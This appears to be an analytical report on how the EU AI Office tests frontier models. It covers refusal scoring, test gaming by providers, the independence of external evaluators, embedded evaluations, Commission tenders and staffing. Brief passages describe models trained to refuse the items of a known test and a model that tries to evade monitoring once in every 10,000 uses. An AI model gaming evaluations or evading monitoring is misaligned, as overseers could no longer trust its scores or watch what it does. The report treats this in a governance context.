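Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice. But if a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and refuses 10, this rule gives it a score of 50, while a provider that counted refusals as failures would report 40. If a tier started at 45, whether the model reached it would depend only on the scoring rule.

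A binding protocol would settle such questions in advance, but it wouldn't necessarily free the rules from industry influence. Gardhouse and colleagues note that JTC 21's members come largely from industry and civil society groups often lack the resources to take part. They also report concerns that leading US providers had privileged access near the end of the Code's drafting.

Martino Lena doubts that regulators can set fixed safety standards while the technology moves so fast. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the value judgements providers make, such as how to treat refusals. Providers could choose freely but would have to disclose and explain each choice. The AI Office could then see which providers were outliers, though it would learn less from the comparison if they all made the same convenient choice.

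Providers can game either approach. A provider can train its model to refuse exactly the requests in a public fixed test or, if it is allowed to choose the test, pick one that is likely to give the result it wants. If a model is right at the threshold of a tier, and each of five equally good tests has an independent 50 per cent chance of placing it below, the chance that at least one does so is 97 per cent. The Code requires providers to report all relevant results, so they can't run all five and hide the bad ones, but they can still run only the test they expect to be most favourable. A fixed test is easier to protect from gaming, because the AI Office could publish the method, keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly.

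Standards can become outdated, which is a better argument for discretion. A protocol with a limit of 2.5 million tokens would now badly understate what the best models can do, and amending it could take years. One answer is to standardise a procedure instead of a number. For example, the protocol could require testers to keep doubling the token budget until a doubling adds less than 2 percentage points to the score. This rule would adapt to better models without an amendment. However, in AISI's hacking tests each doubling added roughly the same amount, so testers might never reach the stopping point. The protocol would also need a spending limit, which someone would have to update.

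Binding protocols could also waste money by forcing providers to run tests that have little to do with their models. But leaving test design to each provider duplicates work. If 15 providers each design a test for each of the four specified risks, they have to build 60 tests, and the AI Office has to understand all of them. Common protocols would reduce the number to four. The Code's recitals already encourage providers to share methods and infrastructure.

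The Commission may be able to make binding rules. *Article 56* of the EU AI Act, as originally adopted, lets it set "common rules" for the duties in Article 55 if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Declaring the whole Code inadequate to fix the settings of a hacking test would be drastic, and new guidance or a revised Code would be more proportionate.

Requiring two kinds of test would be best. Every provider would run a small common test under fixed conditions, to make results comparable, and the best test it could devise, to keep up with the state of the art. A provider could not use a low score on the common test to dismiss a higher score on its own test. The common test would also help to check how hard each provider had tried to elicit its model's capabilities. If two models each solved 30 per cent of the common tasks, but their providers' own tests on a shared set of harder tasks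 gave 40 and 60 per cent, the AI Office would have good reason to ask the provider with the lower score about its elicitation.

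## Who runs the tests: providers, independent evaluators and the AI Office

A common test would make results easier to compare, but some results would still deserve more trust than others. Suppose a provider's critical tier for hacking starts at 60 per cent of tasks solved. Four testers give its model the same 100 tasks, and each reports that the model solved 40.

| Tester | Access | Main reason to doubt the result |
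|---|---|---|
| The provider's own staff | Every version of the model, its training data and its logs | The provider benefits from a score below 60 |
| An outside evaluator | The public version, through the normal interface | Refusals may hide some of the model's ability |
| An outside evaluator | The version with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning and past results | The provider may have chosen and paid the evaluator |
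| The AI Office | The same, with tasks the provider has never seen | Its testers may know the model less well than the provider's staff do |

The provider's staff may be the most skilled at testing the model, because they know it best. But any improvement they make to the test could push the score towards a tier that delays their employer's product. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) lists this conflict of interest among the main problems in assigning evaluation work.

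The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives three reasons to bring in outsiders: to confirm a company's claims, to add independent methods and to supplement its expertise. A provider that only lacks expertise, such as a virologist's, can hire a consultant, but an outsider asked to confirm the provider's claims must be free to reject them.

### What the Code means by "independent"

Under the *Code of Practice*, an independent external evaluator does not depend on the provider financially, operationally or in its management, and reaches its conclusions free from the provider's control. An evaluator would presumably lack financial independence if it needed the provider's money, and management independence if the provider could dismiss its director.

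Operational independence is harder to define. Nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model unless the provider supplies access, computing power and usually some technical help. If relying on this support counted as dependence, no evaluator would qualify as independent. It is more workable to ask whether the provider can use its support to influence the result, for example by withdrawing access halfway through a test that is going badly.

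### Qualifications, access and time

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires every evaluation team, internal or external, to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being tested. The Code's signs of expertise include a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a widely used evaluation, and three years of applied work in the field. A team of skilled programmers with no background in biology would not be suitable for a test of pathogen design.

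The provider must give the evaluation team adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider must also supply enough computing power to repeat runs, engineers who can look for software faults and refusals, and information such as earlier results.

The Code gives at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 42.6 hours. Eleven runs of that length, one after another, would take about 19 days and leave little more than a week for setting up the test and reading the transcripts. Running them in parallel would solve that problem, but a study of 280 people doing laboratory work could still easily take three months.

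Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluations in addition to the provider's own. The evaluators must be experts in the risk, have experience testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. The provider may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission, which prevents it from training its next model on that data.

A provider doesn't need an external evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer", or if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint a qualified one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

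Exempting a provider that has searched for an evaluator and found none is reasonable in a field with few specialists, but it could reward providers for making bad offers. A provider might advertise a low fee, demand a veto over publication and receive no applications. The AI Office should ask to see the terms of the call as well as its dates. The Code also doesn't specify how much extra margin a provider must add when it has no independent evaluator, so failing to find one could make almost no difference to the provider.

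### Scoring the evaluators

The AI Office is developing a way to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. Of the 20 organisations it had selected, 19 took part. Its report followed on 21 October.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* proposes that qualified evaluators must have expertise in the risk and the skills to test for it, and that independent evaluators must be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants gave the proposal positive feedback but also raised concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

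Unsurprisingly, money and management needed the most clarification. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) favoured organisations with experience of evaluating these models or a strong record in AI governance. Many experienced evaluators have worked for providers, so some participants were probably commenting on a scale that could later count against them. The AI Office needs their knowledge, but it shouldn't let them decide how much provider funding is acceptable.

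When the AI Office combines an evaluator's scores, requiring a minimum for each criterion would be safer than taking an average. Suppose one evaluator gets 9 out of 10 for qualifications and 3 for independence, while another gets 6 for both. Both average 6, but the first might have reason to play down a serious flaw it finds, and the average would hide its low independence score.

The July proposal covers only evaluators that providers engage. It doesn't cover the Act's scientific panel, whose members are barred from working for or contracting with a provider, or the experts the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations. In its April comments on the Commission's draft enforcement rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended stronger independence and competence criteria for experts.

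### When the provider pays

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that other funding arrangements may become promising once the field is more developed. Apollo doesn't accept pay that depends on its findings, or separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

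Those rules deal with the most obvious ways to buy a result. They don't remove the incentive to win the next contract. Suppose an evaluator earns €300,000 from each of four evaluations a year for one provider, and a critical report would lower its chance of keeping the work from 90 to 50 per cent. The report would cost it an expected €480,000:

(0.90 − 0.50) × 4 × €300,000 = €480,000

A payment of €480,000 from a provider is 4 per cent of revenue for an evaluator that earns €12 million a year, and 24 per cent for one that earns €2 million. The smaller evaluator might have to cut staff if it lost that money. A strict reading of "no financial dependence" would rule out both, as well as most other professional evaluators, unless somebody other than the provider paid them. A better criterion would be a published maximum for the share of an evaluator's revenue that comes from the provider. Whether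 Apollo met it would depend on how many other clients it had.

Accenture is a harder case. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting company to evaluate its models from inside. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The Next Web's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, although it believes a pooled fund or government should pay for them. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

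Accenture as a whole could survive the loss of Anthropic's fees, so it might do well on the revenue test. But Faculty could depend much more on those fees, and a score for the parent company would not reflect this. Accenture also helps other businesses deploy AI. If it reported that Claude was unsafe, it might have to explain to its clients why it had built their systems on Claude.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, was published on the day of the announcement. It says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate, a condition Accenture appears to fail. This is stricter than a ban on pay that depends on the findings, and it would be a sensible addition to the AI Office's criteria.

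Pooled funding would help most if providers also stopped choosing their own evaluators. An evaluator paid from a common fund would still have the same reason to please the provider that chose it. If the AI Office chose instead, an evaluator could write a critical report without losing its next contract, even if the provider's money paid for the work.

### Conflicts outside the contract

The AI Evaluator Forum also has a standard for independence, AEF-1, with a checklist for evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist misses many ordinary conflicts of interest. For example, one question is whether anyone on the evaluation team "simultaneously" works for the provider or a direct competitor. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the answer was no, which was accurate even though one evaluator was discussing a job with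 Anthropic.

Independence checks can also miss an evaluator's past work for a provider. A researcher who had advised OpenAI on persuasion risks later co-wrote a report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI for METR and contributed to a report covering OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the recent employment. These cases don't show that anyone softened a finding, but scientific journals routinely ask about such ties. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

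Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard rules out control by the provider but not by its competitors. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, though there is no public evidence that it has any control over the company. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent the assessment. The Code's definition has the same gap, because it covers dependence only on the provider whose model is under test. An evaluator that depends on a rival might judge the model too harshly, which would be as unreliable as judging it too leniently.

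Excluding everyone with such a tie would be a mistake, because many people who can test a frontier model learned how by working on one. The American heart associations use a compromise for their medical guidelines. A panel member with a tie to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, a former employee of a provider could help design a test and leave others to score it and write the conclusions.

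### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded evaluation, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations uses this definition.

The main argument for this approach is that testing the finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's controls, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates both problems.

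Access to records can also reveal rare behaviour. If a model tries to evade monitoring once in every 10,000 uses, an outsider who runs 300 trials has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it. The logs of a million internal uses would contain about 100 cases, although the evaluators would still need a reliable way to find them. Logs also show how a model behaves during real work, which it is less likely to mistake for a test.

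Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs in internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

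That last right is valuable because it helps readers judge the evaluators' findings. If evaluators ask for the logs of twelve internal systems and receive nine, readers need to know about the other three before they accept a finding that the evaluators saw nothing wrong.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) would go further than a four-month project. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. The assessments should cover at least how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

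The longer evaluators stay with a provider, the harder it may be for them to remain independent. They share a workplace with the people whose work they judge, and some may hope to join them. The provider also controls much of what evaluators see and can try to control what they publish. According to The Next Web's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October 2026 because they worried about trade secrets. Both had recently promised to let evaluators work freely.

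The companies gave Reuters a milder account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but doesn't want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts. OpenAI's arrangement is easier to reconcile with the Code, because a provider that can refuse to approve an entire report has some control over the published conclusions, even if it never uses that power.

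Some proposed safeguards against leaks could make evaluators less independent. One proposal would ban evaluators from working at two companies at once. This would protect trade secrets, but it could make a small evaluator financially dependent on a single client. Another would have company staff watch the evaluators at work. The provider might then learn the test questions, which the Code's ban on storing and analysing test inputs is meant to prevent.

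The AI Office has put several of these problems on the agenda for January:

- how to judge evaluators whose earlier work is confidential, and whether to grade them publicly;
- what they should see, such as training data, internal logs and incident records, and for how long;
- who resolves a dispute if they want to widen the assessment;
- what they may publish, and on what grounds and for how long a provider may delay or redact it;
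- whether individual evaluators should rotate, or wait before taking a job with the provider.

The last item would address several of the conflicts Bak-Coleman found. Rotation has a drawback, because a new evaluator may need weeks to learn how a company works. A team of six that replaced two people every four months would keep some of that knowledge while limiting each person's stay to a year.

Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading companies, according to Martino Lena. Public money would presumably pay their salaries, so they would not depend on contracts from providers. Martino Lena considers access necessary but warns that it doesn't determine what counts as safe or when testing has been thorough enough. Even an EU team inside the company could end up checking the model against tiers that the provider had written.

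### The Commission's own tests

The European Commission is paying contractors to develop its own tests and thresholds. Its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Four lots each cover one of the Code's specified systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth covers software, cloud support and methods for running complex tests on AI agents.

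For each of the five risk lots, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and corresponding thresholds. They then fit existing public tests into that risk model and build new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. They also create a reference procedure and a template for reporting results. They brief the AI Office regularly on new models and incidents, and carry out red-teaming and uplift studies on request.

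The thresholds could be the most important product, because the AI Office has published no figure of its own to compare with providers' tiers. A contractor's threshold would not bind providers. But if the contractor set the critical level for hacking at 40 per cent on a given test and a provider had set it at 60, the AI Office could ask the provider about the difference.

The whole tender is worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Spread evenly over three years, that is about €3 million a year, or €500,000 for each of the six lots, though the scope varies between lots. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest $400 million a year in evaluation, more than a hundred times as much. The comparison leaves out the AI Office's own staff, but with a budget this much smaller, the Commission will have to choose its tests carefully.

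A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the CBRN lot. FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). The work will take three years. The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on sociotechnical risks with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and Algorithm Audit, and with academics from Leiden and Oxford. That project started in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028.

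FAR.AI is the subcontractor responsible for red-teaming on the harmful manipulation lot, but its announcement doesn't name the lead contractor. The lot also requires experiments with human participants, preferably in the EU, where Google's study recruited nobody. At an assumed €15 per participant, a study of 10,000 people would cost €150,000, nearly a third of an average lot's annual budget. The contractors could afford to run such a study in the EU, but not for every new model.

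The contractors come from a small field, and some also supply model providers. Prandi and colleagues found tests listed under SecureBio's name in documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. SecureBio's experience is a good reason to hire it. But if its private test for the Commission closely resembled the ones providers already use, a model trained to do well on those might also do well on the private test. A different contractor could check for overlap.

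### Private tests and public ones

A private test is harder to prepare for. If a model solves 80 per cent of a public set of tasks but only 50 per cent of a private set, the public answers may have been in its training data, or the private tasks may be harder. To check, the AI Office could run both sets on a model trained before the public set was released. If that model scored about the same on each, the newer model's gap would be much stronger evidence that the public answers were in its training data.

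Keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder to find. Anyone can examine a public test and report a wrong answer key or a broken tool, but only reviewers arranged by the Commission can examine a private one. Suppose correct solutions to 8 of 100 private tasks are marked wrong. A model that solved 44 tasks might score 40, and nobody outside the project would know. The error would be especially serious if it affected whether the Commission restricted a model or fined its provider, because the provider could hardly contest a result it couldn't inspect.

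The tasks may not stay private for long, either, because they pass through the provider's computers when the AI Office tests a model through the provider's interface. The Code bars signatories from keeping external evaluators' test data without permission, and the AI Office would need a similar commitment from providers for its own tests. Otherwise it would have to treat each set of tasks as compromised after one use, or run the model on equipment that the provider doesn't control.

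The best arrangement is probably to keep the live tasks private but publish the risk model, the scoring rules and retired tasks. Some biological tasks would be too dangerous to publish even after they are retired. Independent experts could inspect those in confidence, and the AI Office could publish their assessment of the test.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. He is a partner in a firm that represents providers, so he has seen the process from their side.

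In his account, the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose and pose systemic risk, prepared their documents and, where necessary, appointed a representative. It also expects them to have signed the Code or found another way to comply with the duties its three chapters cover. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He found the supervision very cooperative before August.

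These requests are a sensible start, although they give the AI Office documents rather than test results of its own. If a provider can't say how many times it ran a test or who chose its external evaluator, the AI Office learns something important without running the model. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

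The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, as reported by Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Suppose a full test needs three people for 20 business days on each of the four specified risks, or 240 working days per model. If all 36 staff did nothing else and each worked 220 days a year, they could test:

(36 × 220) ÷ 240 = 33 models a year

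If they spent half their time reading Model Reports, managing contractors and answering providers, the number would fall to about 16. That might be enough to test the leading models from the 5 to 15 providers the Code's drafters had in mind, but it would not be enough if tens of models crossed the compute threshold and the unit had to test several versions of each.

The unit will therefore have to rely on providers' results for most models and choose a few to test itself. It could concentrate on models that are close to a tier, have unusually low scores or come from providers that claimed an exemption from external evaluation. It should also pick some at random. If it tested a random 20 per cent of models without warning, a provider that released five a year would have about a 67 per cent chance of having at least one tested.
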